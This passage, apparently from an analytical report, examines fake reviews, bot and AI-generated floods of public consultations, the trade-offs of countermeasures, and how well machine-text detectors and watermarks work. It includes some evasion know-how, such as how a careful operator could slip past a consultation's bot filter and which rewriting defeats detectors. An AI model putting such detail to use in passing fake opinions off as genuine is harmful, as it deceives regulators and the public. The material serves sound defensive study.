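where r is the number of good ratings and s is the number of bad ones. It estimates the chance that the next customer will be satisfied. Before anyone has rated the seller, the method treats every satisfaction rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each rating then makes some rates more probable and others less, which gives a curve called a beta distribution, and the score is the average of that curve. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. A new seller therefore starts at 0.5, and one good rating raises the score to 0.67 instead of a perfect 1.

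A restaurant with 12 good ratings and 8 bad ones scores 13/22, or 0.59. If the owner adds 30 fake good ratings, the score becomes 43/52, or 0.83.

| Restaurant | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, genuine ratings only | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Small, with 30 fake good ratings | 42 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Small, with 30 fake bad ratings from a rival | 12 | 38 | 0.25 |
| Large, genuine ratings only | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
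| Large, with 30 fake good ratings | 430 | 100 | 0.81 |

Thirty fake ratings can lift a small restaurant above a competitor with 500 genuine ones, but the same number would barely change the competitor's score. Small businesses and new products are therefore the easiest to promote or sabotage with fake ratings.

The fakes also make the score look more reliable. When the owner adds them, the standard deviation of the beta distribution, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If a site displayed this uncertainty beside each score, the false score would look about twice as precise as the original.

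Operators can also use new identities to escape a bad record. A seller with 2 good and 18 bad ratings scores 0.14, but can get back to 0.5 by closing the account and opening a new one.

One defence is to give ratings from new accounts less weight. If the site counts each as a tenth of a rating, and the restaurant's 20 genuine ratings all came from established customers, the 30 fakes raise its score only to 16/25, or 0.64. But ratings from honest newcomers also lose nine-tenths of their weight, which disadvantages them and the businesses that mostly serve them. The lower weighting also gives operators a reason to build up accounts that look old and trusted.

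### What a written review used to prove

A star rating takes one click, so many readers check the written reviews for evidence of real customers. Suppose half of a site's reviews are fake. If 60% of genuine customers mention details, such as what they ordered and how long it took to arrive, but only 10% of hired reviewers invent any, a detailed review has an 86% chance of being genuine. If fake reviews contain details as often as genuine ones, that chance is only 50%, and the details don't help readers identify the genuine ones.

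Details in a review were useful evidence that the reviewer was a real customer only because they took more effort to invent than to remember. A language model can invent them in seconds. It can also give each fake reviewer a different complaint to balance the praise, which removes the uniform enthusiasm that might have made a reader suspicious.

A long posting history used to be even better evidence, because it took more work. An operator who wanted 30 accounts that had each commented twice a week for a year needed someone to write 3,120 comments. At five minutes each, that is 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Now a program can write them, and they can be good enough to earn other users' approval, as comments from the Zurich researchers' accounts did on Reddit.

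A language model can't make an account older, so an account's age is still evidence, though mainly that the operator planned ahead or bought an old account. Proof of purchase also keeps some of its value, because buying the product costs money however little the review costs. But a seller who wants fake reviews can refund the buyers, so the proof costs little more than postage.

### How the United States enforces its fake-review rule

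Regulators can pursue the business that profits from a review without working out how much effort went into it. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits selling or buying fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also restricts undisclosed reviews by company insiders and bans businesses from buying or selling fake indicators of influence, such as bot followers. According to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule treats star ratings with no text as reviews too, so the restaurant's 30 fake ratings would break it.

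The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each fake review as a separate violation, a business that ordered 200 of them could face up to $10.6 million.

The FTC took little visible action under the rule for more than a year after it took effect in October 2024. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the letter template, which mentioned conduct such as rewarding employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. The companies had five business days to confirm a plan for complying.

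Formal cases followed in the spring (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that they claimed would make children and teenagers taller. The agency accused them of offering customers incentives for five-star reviews, having employees post fake ones and using invented social media profiles to praise the product. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair companies that didn't exist and gave them five-star reviews.

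Two larger actions in the autumn also involved reviews. Newsroom America reported in October that a federal court had halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, amid FTC allegations of false promises and deceptive reviews. In November the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it had misled customers about shipping times, the origin of its cotton and its reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the FTC accused Shein of suppressing negative reviews, and that the agency's consumer protection director said it had misled people about "the authenticity of its customer reviews". Shein doesn't admit liability, and a judge still has to approve the settlement (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). Because the settlement also covers other allegations,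 it doesn't show what fake or missing reviews cost a company. Neither journalist connects it to the 2024 rule.

None of the review practices in these cases required a language model, so the cases are poor evidence about AI-generated reviews. Legal enforcement also requires a company that investigators can identify and a court can reach. A handful of cases in two years may frighten established retailers, but an anonymous seller who can abandon one account and open another risks much less.

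### The UK vaping consultation

Governments also count opinions. From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) consulted the public on raising the age at which people can buy tobacco and on measures to stop children vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The online form had tick-box questions and 27 optional text boxes of up to 300 words each.

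The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the department received 118,756 responses and concluded that bots (automated programs) had sent 90,835 of them. The data in these responses didn't fit the path that people took through the form when they filled it in by hand. Many of the responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. The department discarded the bot responses and analysed the other 27,921.

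In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the discarded responses in *Tobacco Control*, based on a freedom of information request to DHSC. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their findings in detail. All but two of the 90,835 flagged responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. These respondents also claimed to have heard about the consultation through social media.

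Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose them. Assuming everyone with a valid response answered the question, about 22,200 people supported the restrictions, which is 79.6% of the 27,921 valid responses but only 18.7% of all 118,756 responses.

The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes and no free text, so a short script that repeatedly ticks the same boxes could have produced all of them without a language model. The Guardian nevertheless described the senders as AI bots, as did Bowthorpe (2026) in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, written for the medical site Doctors.net.uk. Someone might have used a chatbot to help write such a script, but nothing in the published findings suggests it, and Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology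 the senders used.

They also couldn't check whether DHSC had flagged the right responses. The department refused their first request because of the cost, and a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released the content of the flagged responses and a summary table, but not the technical data that would show where the responses came from or how quickly they arrived. The answers were almost all identical, which makes a large error unlikely. Tens of thousands of people acting independently would probably have answered other questions as well, and at least a few hundred would have ticked a different box. The filter could still have caught some real people who felt strongly about vapes and skipped everything else.

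Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore say they can't attribute the responses to anyone from the information they received, but that the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and is consistent with the tobacco industry's past behaviour. They cite an earlier example of mass submissions, a consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns. The answers show which policy the sender opposed, but that doesn't identify the sender, because many people and companies opposed it, including vape sellers with no connection to tobacco firms. DHSC asked respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did, but it didn't ask directly about links to vaping companies.

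The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the research as the first peer-reviewed evidence of bot interference in a formal public health consultation. The interference failed. DHSC excluded the responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. But the campaign was crude. A more careful operator would have answered the questions in the normal order, spread the submissions over eight weeks and many internet addresses, and used a language model to fill in some of the text boxes. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", and that the danger therefore lies in later campaigns that are harder to catch.

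Even with the bot responses removed, the respondents weren't representative of the population. People aged 35 to 54 supplied 47.7% of the valid individual responses but make up about 26% of the population, while those aged 75 or over supplied 2.4% and make up 8.7%. The 79.6% figure describes only the people who chose to respond, so it doesn't measure support for the restrictions across Britain.

### When real people send the flood

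A 2026 consultation on European tobacco rules was in some ways the reverse of the British one, because the submissions included a lot of AI-written text and the people behind it appear to have been real. It received 88,000 contributions in a month, when similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), from the French campaign group the National Committee Against Smoking, summarises an investigation by the Dutch news teams Pointer and NOS. It reports that the teams analysed more than 65,000 contributions and concluded that AI had written 22,500 of them.

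Nearly all of those responses came from one tool, which the tobacco company Philip Morris International had built for a campaign called "Your Voice Your Choice". Posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers directed people to it, and the company's name appeared only in small print. Users said whether they smoked and chose the issues that mattered to them from a list of 11, only one of which favoured stricter rules. The tool then wrote a first-person response for them to submit. In at least 50 cases, it added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't chosen.

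If each submission came from a different customer, the number of people was accurate. The submissions were still deceptive because their wording presented a company's arguments as the customers' own thoughts, and the sponsor was half hidden. They would all have passed a check for duplicate identities and a check that each came from a human.

A large number of responses is, by itself, even weaker evidence of deception. An earlier EU consultation, on tobacco taxes, drew about 18,500 responses in the autumn of 2025. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026) found several large groups of near-identical submissions and interpreted them as signs of coordination. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, argued that a tax that would affect tens of millions of people could draw that many responses without a conspiracy, and noted that 4.6 million people responded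 to the EU's 2018 consultation on changing the clocks. These positions are compatible, because people who send a common template may still agree with what it says.

Most of the surges that public bodies now blame on AI seem to come from people with genuine requests. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that puts a public service under serious strain. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the 2,288 services they considered met all three conditions.

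In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The requests often grew longer as well as more numerous. German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some letters in German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants there now challenge refusals more often because doing so has become easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often.

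Most of the 84 cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. Some involved individual fraud, such as disability benefit claims in Brazil that used AI-generated medical certificates. Only a few were organised hostile campaigns, such as those to challenge the registration of large numbers of American voters or overwhelm agencies with freedom of information requests.

Schmitz and colleagues do not treat their collection as a measure of how common flooding is. Their search collected only positive cases, only 25 of the 84 had figures for demand over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release. Officials could also be blaming AI for surges that had other causes. The collection does show that officials in many places face floods that they don't regard as attacks. A filter that treated volume as proof of deception would also reject the people contributing to those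 floods.

A flood of submissions can come from ordinary public support. *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, an essay by RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of democratic participation, describes a Sydney go-kart track that was in danger of losing its lease and asked its followers for help. With the aid of AI, they sent the city council 3,682 submissions, compared with a previous record of 800 for a development application. The track's operator calculated that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. The submissions averaged only 94 words each, so the burden came from their number, because many people liked the track and writing to the council had become easy.

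### Repairs and whom they shut out

Public bodies and platforms can make it harder to take part, check who is taking part, or stop relying on the number of responses, but each of these measures excludes some people.

| Repair | What it stops | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Mass submissions by operators with little money | People who are poor or can't easily pay online |
| Identity checks | One person posing as many | People without documents, or who need to stay anonymous |
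| Proof of personhood | One person posing as many, without collecting names | People who can't or won't enrol |
| Random sampling of people | Campaigns by people who choose to take part | Those not selected, even if the decision affects them most |
| Weighing arguments | Any gain from repeating a point | People who have a preference but no new reason for it |

**Fees** add up with each submission, but their effect depends on how much money the operator has. A fee of one cent per comment would have cost the student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality $77,000, which would probably have stopped the scheme. The same fee would have added about $85,000 to the $4.2 million spent on the broadband industry's campaign. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles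 deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and may not deter hostile operators at all. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

**Identity checks** let a public body enforce one response per person. Requiring a government digital identity would have made the vaping bots much harder to run, because their operator would have needed tens of thousands of stolen or borrowed identities. More than 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, though the quality varies widely. A digital identity check wouldn't have stopped the Philip Morris tool, whose users were presumably real people, and it wouldn't stop someone from submitting a 4,000-page letter. A weaker check that asks only for a name and address doesn't prevent impersonation. In the net neutrality consultation, a comment was submitted under a dead person's name. Having to give a name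 may also deter an employee from reporting unsafe working conditions.

**Proof of personhood** is meant to keep the limit of one response per person without revealing who that person is. In a typical design, a trusted organisation checks that someone hasn't enrolled before, perhaps in person or by scanning their eyes, and then issues a secret code that stays on their phone. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. Each person has only one pseudonym per site, so the site can reject a second account. Their pseudonym is different on every site, which prevents sites from matching their records. The phone also proves mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a properly issued secret, without disclosing the secret.

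Unlike a passkey, this credential stops one person from opening fifty accounts on a site, but it can't show that the person wrote the message or believes it. People can rent out their credentials, much as crowdturfing workers rent out their time, so an operator may be able to buy votes from a thousand real people. The scheme also depends on the organisation that enrols everyone. Anyone it lets enrol twice can vote twice, and people in a rural area where it has no office may be unable to vote at all.

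**Random sampling** removes the advantage of turning up in large numbers, provided that officials sample people and not submissions. Reading a random 1,000 of the vaping responses would have saved time, but the department would still have attributed about 765 of them to bots. If officials instead pick 1,000 people from a reliable population register and ask for their views, an operator gains nothing by sending more forms. A sample of that size measures support to within about three percentage points, if everyone selected replies. But it may miss people with unusual knowledge or a lot at stake. If the shopkeepers on a street make up 0.1% of a city's residents, a sample of 1,000 will include about one of them on average, and roughly a third of samples will include none.

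**Weighing arguments** suits consultations that ask for reasons. If residents point out that a cycle lane would block a fire station's exit, the council needs to investigate the exit once, whether the point is made 500 times or 40,000. RadicalxChange proposes a related method for letters to members of the US Congress. Software would group people with similar opinions and look for positions that win support across groups that usually disagree. Ten thousand letters with the same message would count as one view from one group.

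A language model could also attack that method by inventing constituents who disagree about everything except the operator's point. RadicalxChange acknowledges this and relies on checks of where the letters came from to catch it, which brings back the identity problem. It recommends a trial in five to ten congressional offices. Its claim that the tools are robust against flooding will remain largely untested until someone runs such a trial against a determined opponent. Weighing arguments also discards information that officials sometimes need. A council that wants to know how many people would use a new bus route learns more from 500 residents who each say "I would" than from one well-argued letter.

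Some laws already judge a request by its effect instead of its author. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that British public bodies can refuse freedom of information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. The official guidance on vexatious requests focuses on a request's burden, motive and value rather than how someone produced it. That protects people who use a chatbot for a good reason, but staff still have to read enough of each request to judge it.

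Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 25% they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse large numbers of public comments, and in 17% they added obstacles. During one consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. These responses seemed to work, but the study didn't measure their success or count the legitimate users they turned away. Fees and blocks can take effect during a flood, whereas a digital identity system or a redesigned service may take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think governments may end up using obstacles by default, even where a slower fix would exclude fewer people.

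## How reliably can a detector tell machine writing from human writing?

An accurate text detector would let a council screen every comment it received without burdening honest people, as fees, identity checks and waiting periods do. The three main methods are to score how predictable a text is, to train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing, and to look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model added while writing. All three work better on essays than on short comments.

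### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, a probability and then picking one. Software can run the same calculation on text that already exists:

1. The detector feeds the text to a language model one token at a time and notes the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. It turns each probability into a measure of surprise, −log₂ p. A token with a probability of one-half scores 1, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10.
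3. It averages these scores over the whole text. (Researchers often report 2 to the power of this average, which they call perplexity.)
4. If the average falls below a chosen threshold, it labels the text machine-written.

This works because models tend to pick likely words. After "The new cycle lane will hurt local", a model might give "businesses" a probability of 50% and "florists" a probability of 0.1%. Someone who runs a flower shop may well write "florists".

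Predictability also depends on the subject. If someone asks a model for a comment about florists and cargo bikes, the comment will contain words that a detector rates as improbable because it doesn't have the request. Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) corrects for this with a second model. It divides the text's average surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are, by the average surprisal of one model's predictions under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao et al., 2023) instead compares each token with the alternatives a model would have been likely to generate at that point.

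Both methods work without training on examples of machine writing, so in principle they can recognise text from a model their developers never saw. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in their tests while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. The test texts were mostly longer passages, and social media posts proved much harder to classify.

### Training a classifier on paired examples

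Developers can also train a classifier on paired examples of human and machine writing, so that it doesn't learn the wrong differences. If all the human examples were about football and all the machine ones about politics, the classifier could score well just by recognising the topic.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, made pairs from Reddit and Telegram discussions in 17 languages:

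1. They collected 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people. The Reddit messages dated from 2018 or earlier, before modern language models could have written them.
2. They had two open-weight models imitate each person by writing a message for the same point in the discussion, at about the same length. This gave them 263,594 pairs.
3. They trained small language models on most of the pairs, adjusting the models' parameters until they gave machine-written messages higher scores than human ones.
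4. They tested these classifiers on messages from people whose writing had played no part in the training.

They also ran existing detectors on the same messages and on tweets from the fox8 botnet. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the kind of score Antonakaki and Ioannidis used. Here it is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one.

| Detector | New messages | Single fox8 tweets | Whole fox8 accounts |
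|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Paired classifier, based on mBERT | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Paired classifier, based on RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The paired classifiers did best everywhere, but their scores in the first column are inflated because the same two models wrote both the training and the test messages. On single tweets from a real botnet, their scores fell to about 0.72. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used the detector OSM-Det to estimate how much of Medium, Quora and Reddit was machine-written. Its score fell even further, from 0.999 on its developers' test data to 0.62 on the fox8 tweets. That casts more doubt on their estimate for Reddit, where many posts are short, than on their estimate for Medium's articles.

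Length mattered for every type of detector. On messages of up to 50 characters (about ten words), the RoBERTa classifier scored 0.92 and Binoculars 0.62. On messages of more than 150 characters, they scored 0.99 and 0.78.

Detectors' scores also depended on which model wrote the text. Binoculars scored 0.73 on messages from a model with 8 billion parameters but only 0.61 on those from a model with 235 billion. The RoBERTa classifier dropped only from 0.98 to 0.96, presumably because it had trained on text from both. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep retraining detectors on text from the newest models. The classifier also scored only 0.73 in Chinese, compared with at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages.

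Averaging the scores of all an account's tweets raised the mBERT classifier's performance on the fox8 botnet from 0.72 for single tweets to 0.99 for accounts, and 20 tweets per account were enough to reach about 0.97. But the fox8 accounts were identifiable because they had posted refusals, and they used models from early 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that catch these accounts may work less well on more advanced bots, and they advise against banning accounts automatically based on a score.

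A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. OpenAI's old detector did fairly well on the fox8 accounts but flagged 41% of ordinary Twitter users.

Many posts are too short to score. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector to check whether machine-written posts were hiding a fall in human activity. Only posts with at least 200 characters of text could be scored, which in the comparison communities meant 21% of sampled posts in the earlier period and 42% in the later one. Posts and comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22. However, the detector didn't reliably recognise comments in tests on known machine-written text, so the comment scores can't rule out a rise in machine-written comments.

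### Adding a watermark

The first two methods look for habits that a model happens to have. A watermark is a habit that its developer adds on purpose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. Before the model picks a token, software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to sort the vocabulary at random. A share of the vocabulary, γ, becomes the favoured list for that one choice.
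2. The software slightly raises the probability of every favoured token. If "overcast" and "grey" fit equally well and only "grey" is on the list, the model becomes more likely to write "grey".
3. Someone who has the key can later rebuild the list for each position and count how many of the text's T tokens were favoured. This count is g.
4. The tester then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

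A person who doesn't know the key will use about γT favoured tokens by chance. The numerator is how far the actual count exceeds γT. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds γT.

Suppose a watermark favours half of the vocabulary at each step and raises the share of favoured tokens to 65%. In a text of 200 tokens, the tester would expect 100 favoured tokens by chance and find 130. The standard deviation is √50, about 7.07, so the count is 4.2 standard deviations above chance (z = 30/7.07). A 20-token comment with the same share would have 13 favoured tokens instead of the expected 10, and z would be only 1.3.

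| Length | Favoured tokens | z | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (about 15 words) | 13 | 1.3 | 1 in 8 |
| 120 tokens (about 90 words) | 78 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

A threshold low enough to catch the 20-token comment would also flag about one in eight comments written by people. A safer threshold, such as z = 4, would miss that comment. The submissions supporting the Sydney go-kart track averaged 94 words, so a watermark of this strength would have left useful but inconclusive evidence in a typical submission.

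Anthropic's watermark for Claude works differently. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Models ordinarily use random numbers to choose between suitable words. SynthID-Text calculates these numbers from a secret key and the preceding few words. Across many texts, words such as "overcast" and "grey" remain as common as before, but someone with the key can check whether a text's sequence of word choices matches the key. The formula for z doesn't apply directly, but longer texts still provide more evidence.

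When Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for ordinary answers. The watermark depends on the model having a choice of words. A word can't carry the watermark if it is the only correct one, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, so the watermark is weaker in factual passages and computer code.

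Watermark detection has two advantages over other methods. The tester can calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing, and people with an unusual style are no more likely to have their text wrongly flagged. But each watermark key detects only one developer's text, so text that tests negative could still have come from another company's model or an open-weight model without a watermark.

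A positive result can mislead too. Anthropic says its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If a resident writes to the council in Polish and has Claude translate her letter, the English version will test positive even though every opinion in it is hers.

### Skilled readers and rewritten text

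Weiss's survey participants did no better than chance at recognising comments by GPT-2, but later research found that some people are very good at recognising text by newer models. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words was written by a human or a machine. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines.

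Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch. They also mistook about 52% of the human-written ones for machine writing, so they did little better than guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Among five readers who often used models to write or edit, the majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

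The researchers also tested detectors, including on articles that had gone through rewriting intended to evade detection. These are the percentages of machine-written articles that each caught:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, rewritten to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five skilled readers, majority vote | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 77 | 47 |
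| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 60 | 73 | 7 |

Every detector in the table caught all the unaltered GPT-4o articles, so a test without rewriting would have made them look equally good. Each figure comes from only 30 articles, but the gap between 90% and 7% is too large to be due to chance. A version of Pangram that its developer had tuned to catch rewritten text found 97% of the last group, but also wrongly flagged three of the 30 human articles in the same batch.

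The skilled readers noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep repeating "says", while models use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide based on the skilled readers' comments, it caught 76% of the machine-written articles overall but only one of the 30 that had been rewritten to seem human.

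Individual readers were less reliable than the group's vote. One of the five caught 59% of the machine-written articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. The researchers looked for people with a similar background to their best early performer, so the results don't describe everyone who uses a chatbot at work.

The study's results also don't apply to social media posts, which it didn't cover and which give readers far less evidence to judge. At the study's rate of $2 per reader per article, having five people check all 50,000 daily posts on the flooded site described earlier would cost $500,000 a day, although each post would take less time than an article. Skilled readers make more sense for a small number of serious cases, such as a suspected false identity behind a series of opinion pieces.

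Both this study and the one by Trokhymovych and colleagues used models that are more than a year old. Their results show that a detector's performance can fall sharply when models or rewriting methods change, but they don't show how well current detectors recognise text from the leading models.

### People writing in a second language

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

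The researchers attributed the difference to predictability. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which a detector based on surprise counts as signs of machine writing. When the researchers had the essays reworded with a richer vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Later tests show that not all detectors have this problem. In 2024, Hans and colleagues tested the Binoculars detector on essays by English learners, both as written and with the grammar corrected, and measured 99.67% accuracy on each set. The same year, Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. They found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. These detectors were trained on answers to the same kinds of question from a large and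 varied group of candidates, and a social media platform may not have such suitable examples.

The 2023 figure is therefore a poor description of detectors in general, but platforms still need to measure errors separately for different groups of users. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) combined two detectors to look for machine-written text in several languages. They had to ignore one detector's positive results in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in each language. An average across all languages could have hidden these high error rates.

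Even an unbiased detector may affect non-native speakers more, because they have more reason to use a model to tidy their English, as the diner did with her honest restaurant review.

### What a flag means when targets are rare

As with spam filters, a detector's precision depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For a site with a million posts, the sum is:

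| | 2% of posts are targets | 0.1% of posts are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets flagged | 18,000 | 900 |
| Other posts flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, the site would accuse 11 innocent people for every guilty one, because it has 999 innocent posts for each target. If π is the share of posts that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

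πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If only 0.1% of posts are targets, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for 90% of flags to be right. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a tester would need roughly 30,000 human texts without a single false flag to be 95% confident of it. The skilled readers' majority vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but that result is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 2%.

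Macko and colleagues' combined detectors caught 50% of the machine-written texts on a benchmark of social media posts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human ones. On real posts that fact-checkers had examined, the detectors flagged 0.93% of those from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023. Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93% of the flagged posts were machine-written, because that was the lowest precision on any of their benchmarks. But machines had written at least half of the texts in those benchmarks, and precision is much lower when machine-written texts are rare. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. If all the flags from that year were mistakes, and the detectors made mistakes at the same rate in 2023, then about half of the 2023 flags were mistakes too.

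The increase is still evidence that more of the posts were machine-written. An estimate for a whole collection can be accurate despite many individual errors, as long as the error rate is known and stable, but a decision to remove somebody's post depends on the detector being right about that post.

All of this assumes that moderators want to find machine-written posts. Suppose that a deceptive campaign used a model to write 2% of a million posts, and honest people used one to write another 8%. The same detector would flag 18,000 campaign posts, 72,000 honest machine-written posts and 9,000 human-written ones. Only 18% of the flagged posts would come from the campaign, and even a detector that made no errors would raise that share only to 20%.

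### Could detection become impossible?

In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the ranking score used above, where 0.5 means guessing. TV, or total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are. If 60% of machine-written comments contain the word "crucial" and only 10% of human ones do, the difference for the set of comments containing that word is 0.5. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets of texts. It is 0 if the machine writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

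The proof applies the definition of TV to the set of texts that a detector flags. If the detector's false positive rate is f, it can catch at most f + TV of the machine-written texts. The AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, drawn in a square with sides of length 1. The curve can't enter the triangle above the line f + TV. Two sides of that triangle have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1, the area of the square, gives the formula.

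| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most that a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as models get better at imitating people, the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text will shrink and even the best detector will approach guessing. The formula relating TV to detector performance is certain, but the prediction that TV will shrink depends on what developers do. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite as well as to imitate human text, which gives chatbots a recognisable style. A more capable model won't necessarily write more like an ordinary person unless somebody asks it to.

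The formula also gives the minimum TV needed for a given AUROC. An AUROC of 0.97 requires a TV of at least about 0.75, so the messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues generated were still very different from the human ones, even though the models were imitating particular people. Binoculars scored much lower on the same messages because it is a weaker method. A watermark deliberately adds a difference, which makes TV larger for anyone with the key.

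Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit on judging a single text matters much less when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. Unless machine and human writing are exactly the same, the total variation distance (TV) between a collection of each approaches 1, the value at which they can be told apart perfectly, as the collections grow. The number of texts needed rises roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance requires about four times as many texts.

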